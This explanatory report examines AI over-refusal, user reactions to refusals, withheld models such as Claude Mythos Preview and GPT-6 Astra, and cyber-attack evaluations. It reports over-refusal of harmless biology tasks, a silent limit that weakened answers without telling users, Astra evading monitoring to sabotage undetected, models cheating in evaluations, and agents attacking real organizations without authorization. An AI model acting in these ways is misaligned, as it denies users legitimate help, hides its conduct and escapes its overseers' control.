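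OpenAI compared two models whose training differed only in this method. Human reviewers judged the models' answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behavior and rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% of the old one's. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of the comparisons and the old model's in 30%, and the rest were ties. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, some of them harmless, an automated grader scored the two models about equally on safety and the new one about half a point higher on a four-point scale of helpfulness.

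GPT-5, the first model OpenAI released with this training, also beat o3 on both counts, but this is weaker evidence because GPT-5 was more capable in general. Automated grading also calls for some caution, because *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that AI judges rate refusals on ethical grounds more favorably than people do. This is less of a concern here because OpenAI's human reviewers found differences in the same direction as its automated grader did.

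People seem to prefer partial answers to flat refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 participants judge 3,840 pairs of requests and answers. General information without actionable detail reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The user's actual reason for asking made almost no difference to these reactions.

But the change to safe completions leaves some legitimate users worse off. Asked the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 withheld the numbers and pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data. A licensed professional would have got more out of o3. Safe completions spread the loss more evenly, since fewer people are refused outright but more get only part of what they asked for.

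The method also did not end over-refusal at OpenAI, whose later model GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the harmless protein tasks. Training a model to give partial answers only helps if the model is allowed to answer. In Jordan's tests, a separate classifier caused most of the refusals by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the hard part of OR-Bench, so training the model itself to respond more tactfully would not have prevented most of them.

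### How people react to a refusal

The largest public record of users' reactions comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Pasch analyzed 49,938 of these contests, each limited to one prompt, in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025). He labeled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a program that labeled the rest, with 88% accuracy on answers left out of its training. The program separated ethical refusals, such as declining to explain how to hack a computer, from technical ones, such as declining to give today's gold price for lack of access to it.

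Ordinary answers won 36% of their contests, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Against ordinary answers, technical refusals won 13% and ethical refusals only 4%. After Pasch adjusted for which models were competing, answer length and how closely the answers matched the prompt, a technical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 21 percentage points and an ethical refusal by about 37.

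Pasch suggests that people accept a technical limit as a fact about the machine but take an ethical refusal as a judgment of themselves. That is plausible, but another possible explanation is that a technical refusal is sometimes the best answer, since a model that states today's gold price without access to it is making the number up.

Users were slightly more accepting of refusals when the request seemed harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects content such as violence and hate, flagged 30% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds. Refusals won 11% of the contests on flagged prompts and 7% on the others, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Longer refusals also did better, which is consistent with the argument that refusals should include reasons and alternatives.

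Ethical refusals made up only 2.7% of the answers, so the 37-point penalty on them lowers a model's overall win rate by about one point. A developer looking only at the average would barely notice the effect.

Votes like these are weak evidence about purchases. A voter compares two answers to one prompt, for free, and can choose the other model without moving files or rewriting software. A customer chooses a whole product, including its price, speed and skill at tasks that never trigger a refusal. Some voters were also trying to get something the model was right to withhold, so their displeasure isn't an argument against the restriction. People can even be more satisfied with worse answers. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reported an experiment in which participants were less satisfied with refusals than with made-up answers.

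Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from the same website to build a statistical model of how people choose between AI models when some may refuse. In it, companies with proprietary models give better answers and hold larger market shares, but they refuse more, which lets weaker open-weight models compete for the risky requests. Kireyev and Vitorino predict that if every developer had to refuse the same things, the open-weight models would lose that advantage and the market could become more concentrated. The prediction is based on votes by people who weren't paying to use the models.

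Users' behavior after a refusal is better evidence than their votes. A model can refuse a prompt on one occasion and answer it on another, so Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs of real conversations to compare refusals with answers to nearly identical prompts and check whether the user sent another message. Matching the prompts matters because people who ask risky questions tend to leave early anyway. For one model, Koala-13b, refused users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue, but after this adjustment the difference was only 3 points and no longer distinguishable from zero.

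Thirteen combinations of a model and a group of users had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The drop was 17 points for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and 10 points for a version from January 2024. With GPT-4o, it was 8 points among general users and 3 points in a sample chosen for risky prompts.

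Users who kept chatting after a refusal weren't necessarily satisfied, either. Among users of GPT-3.5 in the risky sample, 78% of the messages sent after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. The models are also old, and the data come from free research sites that attract enthusiasts. The study follows users only to their next message, so it doesn't measure whether anyone canceled a subscription.

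### Signs of customers leaving

There is little direct evidence that customers leave because of restrictions, and most of it comes from individuals. Joseph Perla runs a routing company, which sends customers' requests to different AI models. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, from September 2026, he said his users wanted to rely less on Claude "in part" because of its safeguards. He is well placed to know, but people who hire a routing company already want to use several models, and Perla makes money by helping them do so.

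Other accounts mix complaints about restrictions with ordinary reasons for switching. In *I used to love Claude*, a July column on the technology site Android Authority, Grush (2026) complained that Claude increasingly took his questions to be more "nefarious" than they were. He had already been thinking of moving to Google's Gemini because it was better value, and had stayed mainly because Claude was good at following long conversations. If he leaves, even he would find it hard to say how much the restrictions contributed to his decision.

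Programmers can also switch for one kind of task and remain customers for everything else. In November 2026, Pietro Schirano, a former Anthropic employee who runs the software company MagicPath, accused Claude of sabotaging machine-learning research. *Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he built a tool that sends such work to models from OpenAI or Google instead. Anthropic denied any hidden interference and said it had disclosed the limits. A company that only counts its customers would not notice such a partial switch, because the customer stays but spends less.

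Partial switching matters most to Anthropic, whose models are far more popular for programming than as general assistants. A programmer who sends only security questions elsewhere has already connected a second supplier, so can move other tasks later with little effort.

Some users put up with restrictions and stay. The engineer whose security fix Claude Code interrupted wrote that he had run into the problem before, so earlier blocks had not driven him away. A restriction can therefore cause users considerable trouble without reducing the company's sales, especially when its model is the best one for the rest of their work.

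### Can the effect be seen in revenue?

Anthropic's sales show no sign that customers are leaving in large numbers. Its revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its share offering documents. But growth from one quarter to the next slowed sharply, from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. In dollars, the quarterly increase fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

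Growth of 144% in three months could not have lasted long under any policy, though Fable 5's broad classifiers may have contributed to the slowdown, since the third quarter was the first full one in which customers were subject to them. The research group Epoch AI lists market limits, competition, price changes and operational constraints among the usual reasons why such rapid growth slows. Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were also in a price war with Chinese competitors by August. The decline in growth is much gentler when measured year over year. Fortune reported second-quarter revenue of $787 million for 2025, which makes annual growth nearly fifteenfold in the second quarter of 2026 and about twelvefold in the third.

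A substantial loss could easily go unnoticed in these numbers. Suppose the restrictions cost Anthropic 5% of its third-quarter revenue, or nearly $900 million. Without them, it would have earned about $17.8 billion and grown by 54% instead of the reported 47%.

Strong sales don't show that restrictions are harmless to a business either. Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter and OpenAI had $6.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. In the same quarter, Opus 4.7 refused three-quarters of the harmless protein tasks. A company can grow very fast while frustrating one profession, particularly if that profession buys a small share of its product. Anthropic might still have grown a little faster without the refusals.

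The commercial effect of the classifiers also depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done with Fable 5, which is unclear. If it would have released the model without classifiers, every customer the classifiers drove away is a loss. If it would have waited until it had better classifiers, releasing with the broad ones brought in weeks or months of revenue.

On the day in September that Anthropic eased its classifiers, it also released upgraded models, cut by 75% the price of reusing information a model has already processed, and offered businesses new privacy protections. Total sales after that day therefore don't show how much the easing mattered. Comparing biology labs with similar customers who never trigger the classifiers, before and after the change, would come closer, because both groups got the new models and prices.

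Anthropic or OpenAI could also vary a classifier's sensitivity at random between accounts and count how many customers stay. Kireyev points out that this would be ethically difficult, because some accounts would receive answers to risky requests that the company would normally block. A company could avoid most of this problem by varying only how the classifier treats requests in the safety margin, meaning those the company already believes are very probably fine.

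## What happens when a company holds back a whole model?

When a company holds back a whole model, nobody outside an approved group can buy it, and rivals get time to offer a substitute. This restricts customers more than a classifier that blocks some harmless requests, because those customers can still use the model for everything else. AI companies have still held back whole models several times since 2019.

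### Three early cases

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs of English, but published only a small version. The company feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. Some researchers accused OpenAI of stirring up fear to get headlines, and others complained that nobody could check the danger without the model. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original in November and reported no strong evidence of misuse.

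OpenAI had probably overestimated the danger. The graduates' copy was available to anyone for the last eleven weeks of the restriction, and few people seem to have misused it. Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's research director at the time, now runs Anthropic and faces the same accusation from OpenAI.

In April 2022, OpenAI put DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, behind a waiting list. The company blocked violent, sexual and political images and wanted to learn how people would misuse the system before opening it to everyone. In August, the London company Stability AI released a comparable system, Stable Diffusion, as an open-weight model. People could run it on a good home computer and switch off its safety filter. Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, argued that it was better to trust the public than to let one company control the technology.

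Five weeks after Stable Diffusion was released, OpenAI dropped its nearly six-month-old waiting list for DALL-E 2 and credited better filters. That explanation may well be true, since OpenAI had already started to admit a million people in July. But Stable Diffusion had also weakened the case for a waiting list, because people could now use it to make the images OpenAI prohibited.

Google's reasons for caution were vaguer. In May 2021, it presented a chatbot called LaMDA but didn't release it to the public, partly because it made things up and could be offensive. Two of the engineers who had built it left that year, frustrated by that decision. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by some estimates it soon became the fastest-growing consumer product in history, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* Commentators asked how Google had fallen behind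 in a field it had done so much to create. In December, Google's managers told staff that a bad chatbot would damage Google's reputation more than a startup's. But in February 2023, Google announced a chatbot called Bard. An error in Bard's first advertisement helped wipe about $100 billion off the company's market value in a day. In March, Google began to let in people from a waiting list.

Google's case is the clearest of the three examples of competition ending a restriction. Its managers went from defending their caution to announcing a product in about two months, and they can't have stopped the model from making things up in that time. But the caution had protected Google's reputation at least as much as the public, so the case is a poor guide to restrictions meant to prevent serious harm.

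### Why Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview became known before Anthropic was ready to announce it. In March 2026, Fortune reported that a data leak had revealed a new and more powerful model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic announced the model on April 7 and said it did not plan to make it generally available.

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use) within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs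 use to handle video. Automated tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user's account. Anthropic had reported these flaws to the software's maintainers, who fixed them before the announcement.

Anthropic's researchers worried more about the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities than its ability to find them. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), they write that their biggest concern was its ability to turn vulnerabilities into building blocks for an attack and combine these into a complete one. They call this ability one of the main reasons for the limited release.

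Anthropic argued that other developers would soon have models with similar abilities and that some might not restrict access, so people who defend computer systems needed to find and fix as many flaws as possible first. The company also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous answers. It planned to test new safeguards on a weaker Opus model and eventually to offer models as capable as Mythos Preview to everyone.

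This argument only works if rivals are behind, but not far behind. There is little hurry if they are years behind, and defenders get no head start if rivals already sell equally capable models without safeguards.

### Who had access

Anthropic called the program Project Glasswing. Its eleven outside launch partners were the bank JPMorganChase, the nonprofit Linux Foundation, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

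The partners were mostly large companies and foundations, though their software reaches almost everybody. Maintainers of open-source projects could apply for access separately. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* mentions reports that the National Security Agency, an American spy agency, was using the model while CISA, the agency that helps protect civilian networks, had no access. If those reports were right, a program for defenders left out one of the main public bodies responsible for defense. It is unclear whether Anthropic or the government caused this.

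Some independent observers supported the restriction at once. The programmer Simon Willison wrote that it sounded necessary to him because the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, 2026). *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* called the launch a departure from the way companies had released proprietary frontier models (Carvão, 2026). OpenAI had restricted access before, offering GPT-3 only to approved applicants in 2020, but Anthropic chose its users mainly by which systems they could protect.

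### Nine weeks later

On June 9, 63 days after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers and a fallback for risky requests. Vetted users got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. Dianne Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Nolan that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had more confidence in its safeguards.

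Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* points out that Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version in under three months. The underlying ability had not become less dangerous. In one recent test, according to Axios, Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows. The decision therefore depended on the new classifiers, which Anthropic itself judged good enough after tests by its own staff and outsiders. The company had filed confidential paperwork for its share offering just over a week earlier. That gave it a reason to want a popular new product on sale, but it doesn't show that the safeguards were inadequate.

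The restriction therefore lasted nine weeks for people who wanted the model for ordinary programming, but it still applied in December to those who wanted its full hacking ability. In October, Anthropic expanded its program for verified security professionals to three levels of access, and the Glasswing members moved to the level called Specialized Access.

### The rivals' attack

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's decision to restrict the model "fear-based marketing" in *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, an episode of the Core Memory podcast with his co-founder Greg Brockman. He argued that some people have long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group and that fear is an effective way to justify doing so. He also conceded that some of the safety concerns are legitimate.

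Altman's remark contains two accusations. One is that Anthropic profits from alarm, because a company that warns of a danger and also sells protection against it has a reason to exaggerate the danger. The other is that restrictions serve people who want to control AI, which depends on a broader argument about concentrated power. Both could be true even if the danger is real, and Altman's concession suggests he thought it was.

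Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, was harsher in a memo to employees about how to beat Anthropic, which leaked that spring. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Exec Reveals New Strategy in Leaked Memo*, she described Anthropic as a company built on "fear, restriction," and the idea that a small elite should control AI. She also claimed that Anthropic's accounting inflated its annual revenue rate by about $8 billion. Without the inflation, the rate would be $22 billion instead of $30 billion, below OpenAI's $24 billion. She admitted that Anthropic had a significant lead among business customers thanks to its strength in programming, but thought it unwise to depend on one product.

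So the memo shows how OpenAI wanted its staff to think about a competitor, but it isn't evidence about whether Mythos Preview was dangerous. Gizmodo replied that OpenAI had a history of this attitude itself, and quoted Altman saying in the company's early days that he slept better knowing he could have some influence. In Gizmodo's view, OpenAI seemed to object less to a small group controlling AI than to who was in the group.

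### OpenAI's own restrictions

OpenAI was using gated access itself, including for April's GPT-5.4-Cyber, which Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* presented as a move in the competition with Anthropic. By June, according to Axios, OpenAI gave unrestricted access to its cyber models only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners.

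The companies still differed in what they withheld from the public. GPT-5.4-Cyber was a less restricted version of a model the public could already use. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview entirely, even for tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI's arrangement blocks fewer harmless uses, as long as its safeguards hold, and Anthropic adopted a similar one when it released Fable 5.

OpenAI's treatment of Astra is a better test of Altman's criticism because the company rated Astra "Critical" for cyber risk. In early September, OpenAI disclosed that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. One reason was that OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had earlier broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to make the training systems more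 secure.

OpenAI supported the rating with examples much like Anthropic's. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and built an attack that escaped the browser and ran commands on the computer itself when the browser opened a single file. During a test based on 20 recent vulnerabilities, Astra found and used two more that nobody had known about.

OpenAI released the model two days after publishing these results, but reserved the most advanced security work for a small group of testers. It warned everyone else that safety checks might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to security, and it expected the checks to cause more friction at first than it ultimately wanted. By Altman's standard in April, a critic could also have accused OpenAI of fear-based marketing for warning the public about a dangerous new ability while limiting access to it.

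OpenAI could reasonably and consistently hold that Astra needed a delay and Mythos Preview did not, because Astra was much better at hacking. On CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists a success rate of 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Irregular, the security company that developed the test, reports 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

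The alternative to holding a model back was to release it with classifiers, as OpenAI did with Sol, which scored about as high as Mythos Preview on this test. When OpenAI's testers tried to trick Astra and Sol into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and Sol only 59%. Sol's classifiers may have caught many of the requests it failed to refuse. Still, a company that had just built a model this capable could reasonably have doubted in April whether its safeguards were ready.

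OpenAI also released Astra with some known weaknesses. OpenAI's September safety overview acknowledged that when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could sometimes complete acts of sabotage undetected. Its written reasoning was also less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. OpenAI found Astra better behaved than Sol overall and added another layer of monitoring at considerable cost. Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, reached a less favorable result in one area. Its *Updates on AISI's work* summarizes a study in which GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

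### Was the warning exaggerated?

The AI Security Institute has also produced some of the best outside evidence on Mythos Preview. In April it tested the model on hacking puzzles, and the model solved 73% of the expert-level ones. No model could solve puzzles at that level before April 2025. The institute then tested the model on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps from first exploration to full control, and that the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

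This confirmed less than Anthropic had claimed. The simulated network was small and weakly defended, the model began with access to it, and nobody was watching for intruders. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack such networks on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

In May, the security expert Bruce Schneier gave the skeptics a good argument when he pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) that the institute had found GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, comparable to Mythos. If a public model was just as good and no disaster had followed, Anthropic's caution looked excessive.

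Part of the disagreement came from comparing different versions of Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute first tested an early version, then got better results with a later one. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a second network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about one time in four.

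Epoch AI's comparison uses more data. Its researchers combined about fifteen cyber tests, most of which measure how well models build exploits. They estimated that the version of Mythos Preview given to Glasswing partners was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (likely range 3 to 13 months), and that GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead (likely range 1 to 5 months). The ranges overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain. The gap didn't show up in some earlier comparisons because both models scored close to the maximum on older tests.

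The lack of a disaster after GPT-5.5's release is also limited evidence. The public used that model with safeguards, while in April Anthropic was worried about releasing Mythos Preview before it had good safeguards.

Anthropic's claim about finding vulnerabilities is harder to judge. Compared with their 2025 average, 21 major software organizations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April and 262% more in May. Mythos Preview seems to have caused the increase, but Anthropic had also just handed out credits worth up to $100 million, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending.

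Epoch AI gives two reasons to take this possibility seriously. First, the security startup AISLE reported that even small open-weight models could recognize several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, though it is easier to recognize a flaw in a given piece of code than to find it in a large program. Second, Mythos Preview found just one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier AI tools. Curl was a very hard test because those tools had already searched it thoroughly, but that also means they had already found most of its flaws.

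Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was more impressed and compared Mythos Preview to elite security researchers. Epoch AI concludes that the model was a clear advance in building exploits and perhaps a smaller one in finding flaws. It may have helped most by raising fewer of the false alarms that waste people's time.

### From April to December

Later results supported Anthropic's prediction that such abilities would soon spread and improve. The institute measures progress by the length of the hacking tasks that models can reliably complete, where length is the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

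The institute responded by building a harder network, Zero Energy, which follows many recommended security practices. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy, unlike the institute's earlier networks, had no deliberate weak path for a model to find. The table shows how often the models completed each network.

| Network | Model | Runs completed successfully |
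|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed about 15 hours and $168 to break in, and its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, typically needed 43 hours and $429. Both models built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier networks. Henry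 de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote that his team had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer."

These results don't show that a member of the public could have done the same. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes clear that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Nobody was defending the network, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) emphasizes that a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. The results also call for some caution because the institute reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. It had not yet tested models from other companies on Zero Energy, so the results don't show how Mythos Preview would have done.

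They do answer part of the question the institute had left open in April. Within eight months, models could break into a much better protected network without human help. Anthropic's general warning about where hacking ability was heading was therefore not exaggerated. If anything, progress was faster than the institute's experts expected. Anthropic's specific claim about Mythos Preview was well founded for exploits but less certain for discovery. Nobody knows how many attacks a public release in April would have caused.

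Vetting users keeps a powerful model away from criminals, but it does not stop the model from misbehaving in the hands of an honest user. That danger appeared later, during a routine cyber test at the institute, when AI agents took sustained and unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute later investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorized attack through a software supplier. The institute is the kind of user that gated access is meant to let in. For critics who think companies should not build such models yet, this is a strong reason to regard restricted access as too weak.

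### Was the restriction also marketing?

The restriction may have served as marketing even though the danger was real. Project Glasswing put Anthropic's name beside those of the largest technology companies and introduced its most expensive model to the security teams of rich customers. After the free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. These prices were five times what Anthropic later charged for standard Opus 4.8 and two and a half times the price of Fable 5. The program was partly a trial for future buyers, and the credits probably cost Anthropic less than their list value of $100 million.

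Anthropic also presented the danger in a way that suited a publicity campaign. The announcement led with thousands of vulnerabilities and with flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades. These are easy to grasp, but Epoch AI found weaker evidence of a leap in discovering flaws than in building exploits. Exploit building had worried Anthropic's researchers most, and it is harder to explain to the public. This doesn't mean that Anthropic misled anyone, since the announcement included both claims, but it shows how a company can emphasize the more striking parts of an accurate account.

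But Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales of its best model. A company that only wanted attention could have warned about the danger and sold the model anyway. Anthropic would have lost fewer sales if it lacked the computing power to serve such an expensive model to everyone, which outsiders can't easily check. It also could hardly have kept quiet about the model, because the leak in March had already revealed it.

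Several partners also had no incentive to exaggerate Anthropic's achievements. Google and Microsoft sell competing AI products, and Palo Alto Networks partly credited OpenAI's models when it reported finishing a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Anthropic did roughly what it had promised. It said in April that wider access depended on better safeguards, and in June it released a version with new classifiers.

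The most plausible reading is that a real danger led Anthropic to restrict the model, and that Anthropic then used the restriction to its commercial advantage. Altman's phrase fairly describes some of the publicity, but it is a weak explanation of why Anthropic withheld the model, especially now that OpenAI has faced a similar choice with Astra and also decided to wait.

### Why holds have become shorter

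Companies now hold back whole models for much shorter periods than they used to. Astra's hold is counted here from August 7, when OpenAI first warned about the model.

| Model | Hold begins | Wider release | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | November 2019 | Almost 9 months |
| LaMDA | May 2021 | March 2023, as Bard | 22 months |
| DALL-E 2 | April 2022 | September 2022 | Almost 6 months |
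| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | June 2026, as Fable 5 | 9 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 2026 | September 2026 | 4 weeks |

Competition probably explains some of this. An AI company in 2026 has good reason to expect a rival to match its new model within a few months, while Google in 2021 had little reason to hurry. But five cases with different dangers can't establish a trend, and the technology has changed too. GPT-2 was an open-weight model. Anthropic and OpenAI run their newer models themselves, so they can sell most of a model's abilities while restricting access to others. A company may therefore hold back the whole model for less time but restrict its most dangerous abilities for a long time.

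Anthropic doesn't seem to have given in to pressure from a rival in the Mythos case. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic was still well ahead in building exploits when it released Fable 5 in June. OpenAI also continued to restrict its most permissive cyber models. It would have been much clearer evidence of competitive pressure if Anthropic had opened the full hacking ability to everyone while OpenAI kept its restrictions. By December, neither company had opened that ability to everyone.

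How much time this gives defenders depends largely on how quickly open-weight models catch up. In July, the AI Security Institute found that the best of them performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the newer gap applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched it between August and November 2026. The institute warned against assuming this, because it did not know whether open-weight developers could repeat the sudden jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. But on that estimate, restricting hacking ability would have given defenders months, most of them after the public release of Fable 5.

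## What changed after the backlash over Claude Fable 5's limits?

Anthropic had previously withheld a whole model, but on June 9, 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 with only parts withheld. The release came with four limits, and Anthropic had changed all of them by November. Public criticism forced one change within two days. The other three took months, and Anthropic had promised some of them before anyone complained.

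### The three limits in the announcement

Classifiers checked whether requests to Fable 5 involved cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback.

That average covered very different kinds of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety document on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that Fable 5 fell back in 20.9% of its attempts at one set of programming tasks. Fable 5 scored 84.3% on the set, while Mythos 5 scored 88.0% without those safeguards.

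The biology classifier was the biggest departure from Anthropic's earlier practice. The company had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It now blocked most biology and chemistry questions, partly because it had grown worried about well-funded malicious groups and partly because models had gotten better at real scientific work.

One exercise in the system card shows what worried Anthropic. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the six teams included an expert on plant disease. Two of the teams without an expert produced better plans than all three teams with one. The sample was small and the task was defensive, but if the model can make up for missing expertise in protecting a crop, it may do the same for somebody planning to attack one. Anthropic concluded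 that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create new kinds of weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

None of this justifies blocking the question "What is protein?", which triggered a fallback the day after launch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The newsletter judged Fable 5's filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch."

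Before the backlash began, Anthropic had admitted in its announcement that the classifiers were stricter than ideal and had promised to narrow them. It later did so.

### The silent limit

The fourth limit appeared only in the system card, not in the launch announcement. If a user asked Fable 5 for help building frontier language models, it would give a weaker answer without telling them. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, which Anthropic rewrote two days later.

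Fable 5 would answer these requests itself instead of passing them to another model, but Anthropic could change the text the model received, adjust its internal calculations while it answered, or use a small amount of extra training to change how it answered. Weakening a model selectively is hard to do without side effects. Early prototypes made Mythos 5 fail repeatedly at reasoning, in a way Anthropic recorded as apparent distress, though it found no increase in distress with the version it launched.

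Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations. But if all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organizations, and these used Fable 5 as much as the average customer, the limit would have weakened about 30% of their answers. The true share was probably lower, because companies that build AI models tend to be heavy users.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the limit in the system card. The limit would help enforce its terms of service, which ban building competing models, and so avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms." Anthropic also worried about speeding up AI development in general, and especially about helping other developers build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. It said it was uncertain how severe these risks were.

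Anthropic gave a third reason for the limit only after the outcry. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026) that the limit also protected an American lead in advanced chips and the software that runs them. Claude might otherwise help foreign adversaries get more out of their own chips.

The safety reason was based more on expectation than on measurement. In the same system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not seem close to replacing its researchers, and it had not seen AI double the pace of the company's progress. But a model can help a rival without replacing researchers, and a company that waits until the effect is obvious may act too late.

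### What the critics objected to

The backlash began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the backlash united supporters of open-weight models, who often criticize Anthropic, with AI safety experts who usually agree with the company.

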